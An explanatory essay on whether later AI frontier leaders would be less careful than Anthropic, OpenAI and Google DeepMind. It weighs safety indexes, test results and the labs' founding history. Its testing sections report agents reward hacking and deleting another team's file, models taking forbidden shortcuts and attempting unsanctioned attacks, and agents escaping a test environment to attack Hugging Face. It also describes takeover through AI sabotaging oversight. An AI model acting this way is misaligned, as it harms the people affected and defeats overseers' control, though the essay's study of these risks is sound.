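# Whether later AI frontier leaders would be less safety-conscious than today's

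## The claim that later leaders would be less careful

Most people who fear a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would like the technology to arrive later, so that researchers have longer to learn how to make it safe. But some of them argue that today's leading AI companies are unusually concerned about safety, and that a long delay would give other companies or governments time to overtake them. The developer leading during the technology's most dangerous stage might then be less careful than today's leaders.

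### Timelines, catastrophe and today's leaders

In this debate, a *timeline* is the time until AI can do most of the work that human experts do, including AI research. Systems that could do AI research would help build their own successors, and progress might then become very fast. The end point that worries people most is superintelligence, or AI far more capable than any human. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies how the arrival of advanced AI might go, compares three dates for the full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, of 2035 and of 2045. Experts continue to disagree about the date, and Forethought's *Broad Timelines* concludes from this that a reasonable person should spread belief over a wide range of years. Anyone who does so has to consider both a world in which today's companies still lead and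 one in which they dropped out long ago.

"Catastrophe" is used broadly here. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a safety framework, a published policy saying which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. It reserves the word "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic deals separately with laws such as California's SB 53, which attach specific thresholds to the term. People could cause the harm, for example if a small team used a model to make a biological weapon. The AI itself could also cause it, if systems with goals their developers did not intend sabotaged human oversight and eventually took control, which is usually called AI takeover.

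A *frontier leader* is a developer whose most capable model is at or within a few months of the best in the world. As of December 2026, three companies clearly fit: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines results on coding, science, office work and general knowledge into an index. On 17 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took second place on it behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Neon came third a day later, with 61 points (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

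The order within this group changes in weeks. On 27 October, when Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the current version of the index, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places and Google's best model scored 50, eight points behind the first. It is harder to say how far everyone else trails, because the apparent gap depends a good deal on the choice of tests. The same revision widened the gap to the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) from three points to twelve.

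### Who has made the claim

In August 2022, the essayist Scott Alexander tried to explain why people who feared AI did not treat AI companies the way climate activists treat oil companies. He reasoned that a shaming campaign would do the most damage to the companies most susceptible to shame. He considered these to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which all had ties to people worried about AI. If they slowed down, the lead would go to the firms just behind them, such as Facebook and Salesforce. He asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to reach superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook to reach it in 2044. He added a third option, China in 2048, because government regulation might slow every American company at once but would not bind China.

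Alexander's case for the earliest date rested on a guess that OpenAI would probably accept some expense and delay to try whatever alignment measures researchers had by then, even unfinished ones. (Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend.) Facebook's head, Mark Zuckerberg, had called warnings of extinction irresponsible. But the later dates would allow four or eight more years of research. Alexander granted that he had made up the dates. He wrote that the real pair might be 2030 and 2060, and that thirty years might bring advances so thorough that even sceptics would pay attention to them. That concession matters more than the example, because a difference in caution could easily outweigh four years of extra research but might not outweigh thirty. The three-way choice gives no evidence about which gap is realistic.

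A 2023 forum post asking whether short timelines were really bad listed keeping "the good guys in the lead" as one of four reasons for speed. The others were delaying a race with China, making progress smoother, and letting the leading companies set an example that the public could hold others to. As evidence of good intentions, the author cited a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the bad case was "lights out for all of us". The remark seemed sincere to him because such talk could hurt the business. A commenter disagreed, saying that many safety-conscious employees had already left OpenAI and that such remarks reassured those who remained. The author would still have slowed AI progress at that moment if he could, though he was unsure about a complete five-year stop and would probably not have gone back to prevent the founding of OpenAI and DeepMind. Someone can evidently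 believe that later leaders would be less careful and still want delay, if they give more weight to having time for research.

Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity deciding when to launch superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease deciding when to have a risky operation. Waiting may make the surgery safer, but people go on dying in the meantime. Considering only the interests of people now alive, he finds that for many settings of his models it is best to move quickly until the technology is ready, then pause briefly before full deployment. In these models, the risk of a launch falls over time as safety research advances, and does not depend on who launches. Bostrom does mention that a patient would consider whether a more skilful surgeon might become available. The claim about later leaders raises the opposite possibility, that a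 later surgeon may be worse.

Bostrom takes up who would be in charge only when he leaves his models and turns to the ways a pause could go wrong. He lists fourteen. Several have to do with who would build AI afterwards:

- Work continues elsewhere, underground or among "less scrupulous actors or less cooperative states".
- An exemption for national security moves AI from civilian companies into the military, with less transparency and perhaps less competent alignment work.
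- Countries sign an agreement and some of them cheat, so that development goes on in covert programmes.
- The campaign for a pause provokes a reaction in which leading firms play down the risk and push their own safety researchers to the margins.

In the last of these, the same companies stay in the lead but become less careful. Other items have little to do with leadership, such as a recession, or a stockpile of better hardware that makes progress explosive once the pause ends. Bostrom assigns no probabilities to any of them and notes that calls for a pause could also do good, for example by attracting money to safety research. The list shows several ways the worry could come true but gives no reason to think any of them is likely.

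AI companies make this claim too. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the character Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, describes the company's decision to build a technology it considers dangerous as a "calculated bet". The reasoning is that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. Anthropic has an obvious interest in believing this. The argument also concerns only who should lead, not when AI should arrive. It favours AI arriving sooner only if careful developers would lose the lead over time.

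Governments make a similar-sounding argument. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September 2026 that "we can't pause" because the Chinese would not. He feared that China would pull ahead, in which case "nothing else matters". This worry is about national power, and it would apply equally if Chinese developers were more careful.

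### Selective slowdown and later arrival

There are two versions of the claim in these statements, and evidence for one does not automatically support the other.

In the *selective-slowdown* version, only some developers slow down, and they lose the lead directly to the others once the delay exceeds their head start. Alexander's campaign of shame works this way. So does the scenario in *We're not ready*, an essay on pauses and responsible scaling, in which regulation with enough loopholes becomes an honour system, the people most concerned about risk drop out of AI development, and the less concerned race ahead. A commenter on the 2023 essay *AI pause will likely backfire* argued that a halt by a single company or country "differentially advantages the least responsible actors".

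Anthropic now cites this reasoning in support of its own policy. Earlier versions of its framework committed the company to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The 2026 framework separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says the company cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", though it adds that this has not yet happened. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research centre on AI governance, describes a second motive for the change: the old rules gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached a high capability level, because doing so would have triggered very costly measures or even a pause.

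The claim was partly tested in August 2026, when OpenAI paused some model work after finding that its forthcoming model, Astra, posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, while Anthropic insisted that its own safeguards were strong enough for it to continue (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Three months later, OpenAI had the second-best model on Artificial Analysis' index. One limited pause is weak evidence about longer ones. But if OpenAI had fallen behind, the first to gain would have been Anthropic and Google, both of which the claim counts as careful. The general argument tends to overlook that a selective slowdown puts a careless developer in front only if all the careful ones slow down by more than their lead over the rest.

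That is why joint slowdowns are a harder case. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) says each laboratory has reason to keep going as long as its rivals do, even if all would be better off slowing together. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI who signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", argued that survival required coordination to slow down. An agreement among the three leaders would stop them from overtaking one another but leave everyone else free to catch up. An agreement that covered every serious developer would instead amount to a longer timeline for all.

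In the *later-arrival* version, nobody gives up a head start. AI takes longer for everyone, perhaps because the technical problems turn out to be harder than expected, and the lead may change hands in the meantime. Forethought's note gives the most explicit recent account of how this might happen. If AI research becomes fully automatic by the end of 2027, the note predicts that one of the current American front-runners will get there first. For 2035, it still favors an American developer, but other companies or a government project may have overtaken the present leaders. For 2045, it rates China and the United States about equally likely to lead. One of the two authors who gave estimates put the chance of the United States beating China at 95%, 80% and 50% for the three dates. The note also predicts that the people now working on AI safety would lose influence, since many of them work at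 or with today's leading companies and would find it harder to reach the decision-makers of a government project.

The same note nonetheless puts the risk of AI takeover lower on longer timelines, because more money and researchers would go into preventing it, knowledge would accumulate, and progress after automation would probably be slower, leaving more time to react. It holds that a change of leader would instead do harm by making the future less good if humanity kept control. Both authors' estimates of how good that future would be peak at 2035 and fall by 2045, mainly because of the growing influence of authoritarian governments. The note calls the calculation rough and says that doing it on another day could have changed the ranking. Even so, it counts against using the later-arrival version as an argument about catastrophe, because it accepts much of what the claim says about leadership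 and still finds that waiting lowers the risk of takeover.

### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. Today's frontier leaders are unusually careful.
2. The more time passes before AI reaches the critical level, the likelier it is that others will lead.
3. Those others would be less careful.
4. A more careful leader lowers the risk of catastrophe.
5. No general improvement in safety practice cancels the loss.

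"Careful" here means willing to give up speed, money or advantage to lower the risk of catastrophe, judged more by what developers do than by what they say. The first three premises together imply that we should expect later leaders to be less careful than earlier ones. Premise 4 connects this to danger, because the leader's character would hardly matter if the technical problem were so easy that any developer would solve it, or so hard that none could.

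A calculation with invented numbers shows why the argument includes premise 5. Suppose a careful leader runs a 10% risk of catastrophe and a careless one 20%, and that the leader is certainly careful today but has only a 50% chance of being careful in fifteen years. If nothing else changes, the expected risk rises from 10% to 15%. This rise is a *composition effect*, meaning it comes entirely from a change in which developers lead. Now suppose that better methods and stricter rules also cut every developer's risk by a third over those fifteen years. The careful leader's risk falls to about 6.7% and the careless one's to about 13.3%, so the expected risk is back at 10%. This *within-developer effect* exactly offsets the composition effect. If the improvement were any larger, later arrival would be safer even though the leader would, on average, be less careful.

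How hard each premise is to defend depends on the version of the argument. If a selective slowdown lasts long enough, premise 2 follows almost automatically, and if the delay is only a few years, there is little time for general improvement, so premise 5 is also easy to grant. The dispute is then mostly about whether the leaders differ from their pursuers and how much the difference matters. The later-arrival version requires premises 2 and 5 to hold over decades, which is much harder to support with present evidence.

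Premise 2 is about *turnover*, a change in which organisations lead. The same organisation can also grow less careful over the years, which is *drift*. Drift would be another reason to want AI early, before the present leaders become less cautious. It would also make their caution harder to rely on, since it might fail just when it was needed.

Critics of premise 1 reply that the leaders' commitments are too weak to be worth preserving. They can point to the 2026 revision of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic abandoned a commitment not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Critics of premise 5 reply that, given a longer timeline, safety culture could improve across the industry. Safety culture is the set of shared habits and priorities that determine how much attention safety gets when it conflicts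 with other aims.

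## What safety-consciousness means and how developers compare on it today

People who argue about whether today's frontier leaders are unusually careful often use different evidence. Some quote a chief executive on the danger of extinction. Others look at which tests a company ran before releasing a model, or whether anyone inside it had the power to stop the release. A company can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so it helps to compare companies on each one separately.

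### Five senses of the word

The easiest part of safety-consciousness to observe is what a company's leaders say they believe. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment from a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, found that the leaders of the French developer Mistral consistently played down the dangers of frontier AI and sometimes dismissed them. By contrast, Anthropic and OpenAI, within days of each other, endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. All three attached the condition that well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on identical, verifiable terms, and none offered to go first. Leaders can sincerely hold such beliefs without giving anything up.

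By June 2026, five of the nine companies in the index had also put their intentions in writing by publishing a safety framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. But a framework can commit a company to very little. xAI set thresholds for dangerous capabilities but no procedure for how crossing one would affect a release decision, so reviewers considered the thresholds effectively non-binding. The Chinese developer Z.ai had no framework, yet reviewers credited it with some safety research built into its products.

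Daily practice is what staff do before and after a release. The leading companies test versions of their models that they have trained to comply with every request, so that nobody mistakes a refusal for an inability. They also pay outsiders who find ways around their safeguards. Even their practice has large gaps. None of the nine companies had tested its flagship model in a human uplift trial, which is a controlled experiment on how much a model helps people cause real harm. OpenAI disclosed that its model was in broad use inside the company before outside testers finished. No other company disclosed how its external tests related to internal use, so OpenAI may well have looked worse here because it was more open.

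Developers also differ in governance, meaning whether anyone can overrule the people with a commercial interest in going ahead. OpenAI's framework allows the company's leadership to override its Safety Advisory Group. The Future of Life Institute could not establish which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a deployment independently of the executives. Meta's framework gives its board no power over deployment decisions. Anthropic has an officer responsible for its framework and has committed to outside checks on whether it follows its own procedures. Governance deserves particular weight in an argument about the future, because a board with real power might keep a company careful after its safety-minded founders had left.

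A company's behavior when safety requires a sacrifice is the closest measure of the argument's sense of "careful", but also the hardest to study, because the occasions are rare. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. But it had earlier dropped a ban on military work, as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also did between 2024 and 2026. When journalists later pressed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will lose money to defend a particular limit, but much weaker evidence that it would give up its place at the frontier. All four companies have weakened or dropped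 pledges to pause unilaterally.

### The nuclear industry's definition

Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem decades ago. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. The term spread quickly, but people meant different things by it and had no agreed way to assess it. The group tried to settle both questions in its 1991 report, *Safety Culture* (INSAG-4).

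It defined safety culture as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that ensures that nuclear safety issues get, "as an overriding priority", the "attention warranted by their significance". This covers both an organisation's structure and how its people think. The group said that giving safety priority meant an operator's safety policy should make clear that safety comes before production and project schedules whenever they conflict.

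The group accepted that nobody can observe attitudes directly, so it proposed judging them by their visible results, such as having enough experienced staff to work without rushing, or an internal safety unit that is independent and reports to senior management. But it warned that good procedures were not enough if people followed them mechanically. Because it expected every organisation that read the report to answer, "But this is what we do already", it added a long appendix of questions for organisations to ask themselves, and said that nobody should use them as a yes-or-no checklist.

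That warning applies to AI companies, which can publish a framework, appoint an officer and run the listed tests without taking safety seriously. The definition's phrase "warranted by their significance" has a fairly clear meaning in the nuclear industry, where nobody doubts that a reactor can melt down. It is less clear for AI because developers disagree about whether the worst outcome is even possible. A company that thinks extinction is a fantasy could sincerely claim to give it all the attention it deserves. The IAEA's 2016 wording, which ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) reproduces, extends the definition from nuclear plants to protection and safety in general but doesn't resolve this difficulty.

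### Three hard cases

A laboratory fails the nuclear standard if its leaders warn that AI could kill everyone but build it as fast as they can. A nuclear operator who thought its reactor might explode would not be justified in rushing construction because a rival was building one too. Several of the index's reviewers described Anthropic and OpenAI much like such a laboratory, as racing towards AI that improves itself and risking an irreversible loss of control.

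The usual defence is Anthropic's "calculated bet" on keeping careful developers in front. The bet could be right, but it makes the laboratory's caution depend on later using its lead for safety, which has not happened yet. Until it does, an outsider cannot easily distinguish the laboratory from a company that only talks about safety. The warnings are still slight evidence of safety-consciousness, because people who think a danger is real have a reason to look for it and will find it awkward to ignore what they find.

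The opposite case is a firm that dismisses extinction risk but engineers carefully, perhaps because customers and courts punish faulty products. Much of its work would still help prevent catastrophe. Controls that stop an AI agent from deleting a customer's files, for example, should also make it harder for an agent to interfere with human oversight. But the firm would probably not check whether a model behaves well only during testing, since it does not expect to find one that does. This would leave it poorly protected against the kind of failure that worries people most, despite its good protection against familiar ones.

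None of the nine companies fits this description exactly. Alibaba Cloud may come closest. Reviewers found that its models did better than expected on safety benchmarks and that it was more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. They also thought it had properly handled an incident in which an agent acted without permission. Yet it got a failing grade for existential safety. Mistral's leaders openly dismiss the risk, but Mistral has the lowest score of the nine, so it is hardly an example of careful engineering. With so few companies, it is hard to tell whether disbelief and good engineering rarely go together or just happen not to here.

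A secret state project would publish no framework, answer no survey and release no model for outsiders to test, so any public assessment would put it at or near zero. Inside, it might have independent inspectors, ample money and no commercial deadlines, or it might have a minister demanding results and nobody willing to report bad news. An inspector with full access could find out which by applying the IAEA group's questions, but to everyone else the project's caution is unknown rather than low. Still, the group's requirements for managers include audit, review and comparison with others, and a project that hides from everyone loses much of the benefit of comparison.

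### What the Safety Index found

The Summer 2026 edition of the index, published in July, is the broadest recent attempt to compare developers. The Future of Life Institute chose the nine companies it covers mainly for the strength of their models and their continued investment in new ones, with some allowance for regional balance. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. They used public documents, benchmark results, press reports and a 35-question survey sent to each company. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied to the survey.

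Seven experts assigned the grades. Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj and Yi Zeng are academics who work on AI, Robert Trager specialises in its international governance, and Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for regulation. Each expert graded only the domains close to their expertise, against absolute standards, and decided how heavily to weigh each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then averaged the six domains, counting an A as 4.0, a C as 2.0 and an F as 0. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the experts disagreed.

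| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Existential safety | Current harms | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D | C | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | D- |
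| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | D- |

The numerical scores are more informative than the letter grades. OpenAI's score is 0.02 short of a C+, and the institute calls it a C+ in one place. xAI's failing score is only 0.22 below Alibaba Cloud's D-. The three frontier leaders hold the top three places, as one would expect from premise 1, and Anthropic had the best or equal best grade in every domain.

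Existential safety is the domain most relevant to the argument. Its four indicators are a company's strategy for extreme risks, its monitoring and control of models used internally, its published safety research and its support for outside researchers. The leaders, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, did badly, and every other company failed. Reviewers found that even the leaders had "no explicit safety strategy". They scored higher because they had done more research and given more help to outside researchers. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for reducing the risk "sensible but entirely inadequate". The leaders' advantage is therefore in work that might one day contribute to a solution, not in a credible plan for controlling very powerful systems.

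The order below the top three changed a good deal in the half year between the Winter 2025 edition and this one. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place, having published a fuller framework and run more internal and external tests. xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Reviewers saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and criticised its chatbot, Grok, for producing sexualised images of people, including minors.

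Some of xAI's fall may be due to changes in the measurement. The institute added two indicators to the current-harms domain, one on serious incidents and one on military use, and xAI was badly placed on both. xAI had also stopped answering the survey, and responding to it is itself an indicator. Still, rank changes this large within six months suggest that a rival's present score is a poor guide to how careful it would be as a leader in ten years.

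The larger weakness is that an index built on documents and surveys rewards disclosure. Information sharing is one of the six domains, and the grades for frameworks depend mostly on what companies have published. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot easily distinguish poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also says its focus on things it can document may undervalue safety culture. Some important practices, such as spending on security to protect a model's trained parameters, hardly appear because companies seldom reveal them. The institute gave reviewers a briefing on China's rules to make the comparison fairer to Chinese companies, but this could not supply the missing evidence about what those companies do.

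The evidence also goes out of date quickly. Reviewers rated Google DeepMind's reporting on individual models as slightly less detailed than Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) came out in October, four months after the cut-off, and has separate sections on controlling AI systems, independent external testing and the possibility that a model deliberately underperforms in tests. Reviewers might well rate Google's reporting higher in a new edition.

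### How often the models cheat

Testing the models themselves avoids relying on what companies choose to disclose. In December 2026 the security firm Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent gets credit for a task by cheating instead of doing the job. Gray Swan put 20 models through 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks and recorded the share of runs in which each model cheated. It keeps the scenarios private so that developers cannot train on them.

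*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams and deleted a large file that another team was still using. Each scenario variant ran five times. Agents counted as cheating if they tampered with the scorer, reached the goal in a way that defeated its purpose, or crossed a boundary they should have respected.

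OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, and models from these two companies had the seven lowest rates. The four open-weight models ranged from 16.6% to 44.1%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%. So far this looks like the index's ranking.

Google's models do not fit this pattern. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, while Gemini 3.8 Flash, from an earlier generation, cheated in 62.8%, the highest rate of any model. That gap of almost 55 percentage points is larger than the gap between Google's best model and OpenAI's best (about 7 points) or Grok 4.7 (about 43 points), so on this test one developer's models can differ more than developers do. Anthropic's models vary less, but its older Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, more than Gemini 4 Neon. The estimates are also imprecise because the test has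 so few scenarios. The range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so the difference between Anthropic's best models and Google's could be partly chance.

The companies' ranking also changes with the test used. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

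Low rates compared with other models do not make a model trustworthy. The UK government's AI Security Institute used an automated monitor to check each model's reasoning and actions for cheating in its cybersecurity tests. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five models took forbidden shortcuts. They came from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the best results in Gray Swan's test. The institute treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. Behaviour can also get worse from one release to the next. In the institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), OpenAI's new model attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than two of its predecessors.

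A model's behaviour is an imperfect measure of its developer's caution. Customers dislike agents that cheat, so even a company with no interest in catastrophe has a strong commercial reason to train its models not to. A very careful company might discover that its model cheats constantly and decide not to release it, so the model would never appear in a public test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from an offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Four months later, OpenAI released the model with the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test. The low rate reflects how OpenAI trained that model, whereas the July escape was a failure to contain agents during testing.

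### How large the gap is

As a rough comparison, the three leaders' index scores average 2.32 and the other six companies' average 0.75, a difference of about one and a half letter grades. That gap is substantial, but the leaders' average is slightly further from an A than from the other companies' average. The leaders also differ from one another. Google DeepMind's score is about halfway between that of Anthropic, the highest-scoring leader, which is 0.65 higher, and that of Meta, the highest-scoring of the other six, which is 0.69 lower.

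The real difference in caution is probably smaller than these averages imply. Reviewers often graded the weakest companies on little more than an absence of evidence. These companies already score near the minimum, so their actual practices could be better than their grades but hardly worse. The leaders' scores rest partly on claims that no outsider has verified, so they may be too high.

The domain grades also suggest that a good part of the overall gap comes from openness. On information sharing, all three leaders got a B- or better and no rival did better than a D+. On current harms, where reviewers judged benchmark results and reported incidents more than paperwork, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a C-. That domain has little to do with catastrophe, so its grades cannot show that the Chinese companies would handle a dangerous model equally well. Openness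 has some value for safety, since outsiders can only correct mistakes they can see, but it is not the same as being willing to stop.

How much safety-consciousness would be lost if the lead changed hands therefore depends heavily on which company took it. A loss is clearest for xAI, which has a failing grade, no longer answers the survey and makes a model that cheated in half of its runs. It is much less clear for Meta, which is improving, or for the Chinese companies, which reviewers knew less about. One of the index's reviewers thought the companies differed only marginally on the largest risks, and warned that developers were marketing their products as safer than the alternatives.

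Premise 1 holds only as a modest comparison. Anthropic and OpenAI, and less certainly Google DeepMind, test more thoroughly than most of their rivals, publish more and do more research on extreme risks. The later-leader argument depends on a stronger kind of caution, a willingness to accept a serious loss of speed or position to avoid a catastrophe. Neither the index nor Gray Swan's tests can establish that any of these developers has it.

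## How the leading labs came to be founded by people worried about AI

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which score best on current measures of caution, each had founders who had said publicly that AI might end in disaster for humanity. If there was a reason for this that no longer applies, the founders of newer companies should on average be less worried. That would support premise 3, the claim that whoever replaces today's leaders would be less careful.

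### Three foundings

Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines. In a 2011 interview he called AI the "number 1 risk for this century", which NZEdge's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist* repeated when Google bought the company. He put the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and thought nobody had a good estimate. He also gave a reason for building AI despite these fears. Until researchers had a concrete understanding of such systems, he said, abstract analysis of their safety would be very shaky.

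According to Alexander's 2022 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Hassabis said that once superintelligence was close, it might be best to pause improvements to the systems and have the world's best mathematicians study their limits. Alexander guessed that DeepMind had hoped to gather the talent in one place under safety-conscious leaders, so that nobody would have to race.

DeepMind began as an ordinary company with private investors, so its legal form did not protect these hopes. It gained safeguards in 2014, when it was short of money and sold itself to Google, which agreed to create a safety and ethics board. According to TBPN Digest (2026), which summarises an interview with DeepMind's biographer Sebastian Mallaby, the terms also ruled out weapons work and required an independent committee to oversee the deployment of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any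 mental task a human can. Mallaby acknowledged that Hassabis had since not fully kept the military promise.

OpenAI grew out of distrust of Google. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports Musk's testimony that Google's co-founder Larry Page brushed aside his fears about AI in 2015 and called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. Sam Altman was just as alarmed as Musk. In a blog post that year, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He then told a conference that AI would most likely end the world but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies" (Galef, 2015, *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*).

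His private messages were consistent with this. According to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he wrote to Musk in May 2015 that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He wanted safety to be a "first-class requirement" and planned bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

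OpenAI (2015) introduced itself that December as a non-profit that would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. The founders saw this openness partly as a safety measure, because it would keep one company from holding all the power. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) objected with a parable about a world where atomic bombs are easy to build and usually explode on the workbench. The world's leaders send everyone the instructions so that no country can have a monopoly, and everyone dies. When someone sent Elon Musk the post, OpenAI's research director, Ilya Sutskever, answered that the lab should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything helped with recruitment in the meantime.

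By 2017 the founders had concluded that a non-profit could not raise enough money, and they fell out over who would control a for-profit company. Sutskever and his co-founder Greg Brockman warned Musk in an email that his terms could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", as ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reports. Musk left in 2018.

That year OpenAI published a Charter. The company was worried that the last stage of AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The parties would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

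The clause in OpenAI's Charter resembles the argument about later leaders, because OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful rival and assist it, but promised nothing if the rival was careless. The clause also let OpenAI decide whether a rival was careful, how close it was to building AGI and what assistance meant. Elsewhere the Charter says that OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities". Anthropic has the best claim of any company to be a safety-conscious project near the frontier, and OpenAI still competes with it.

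OpenAI later described the clause and a cap on shareholders' returns as ways to align its incentives with a good outcome. The Charter was still on its website in June 2026, but Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, made no such promise. He expected only periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. OpenAI's mission statement had also changed, and the 2024 version did not mention safety, according to Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*. OpenAI restructured its for-profit business the following year. Musk sued over the departure from the non-profit mission, but in May 2026 a jury decided that he had sued too late and did not rule on the merits, according to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*.

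Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI after disputes over safety and over how Altman had handled the company's deal with Microsoft and the release of its GPT-3 model. They started Anthropic in 2021. Daniela Amodei, its president, said the founders were making sure it had "the culture and governance" to develop safe systems as it grew. Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI goes badly wrong at perhaps 10% or 20%.

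Anthropic's founders made it a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits, and later added a trust with the power to choose a majority of the board. The company had a first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. That decision is among the best evidence that any lab has been willing to give up an advantage.

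### Why the early founders were worried

In 2010 nobody could expect to make money soon from trying to build human-level AI. A founder had to believe that it was possible, and few researchers did. Legg told TIME that he used to bring up AGI and its dangers with people to see how they reacted, because many found the subject "completely bonkers". Even inside DeepMind, only a minority were interested in AGI. *What just happened?*, an essay by a researcher who worked at DeepMind and later at OpenAI, says that around 2018 the two teams most serious about AGI had trouble recruiting.

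The few believers often belonged to the same circles, where arguments about AI's dangers also circulated. Millicosm's *Book Review*, on Mallaby's biography, says that Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a convention for believers in superintelligence. There they met Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer best known for warning that AI could kill everyone, who introduced them to their first big investor, Peter Thiel. Thiel liked the investment partly because it was contrarian. *Book review*, another review of the same biography, says that by late 2012 he was unwilling to invest more because AI had become too expensive and too mainstream.

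This is a *selection effect*. The conditions of the time favoured founders who believed in AGI, and most of them had heard why it might be dangerous. After ChatGPT showed that people would pay for language models, entrepreneurs no longer needed to believe in AGI, or know others who did, to start a lab. The share of new founders who worried about AI should therefore have fallen after 2022.

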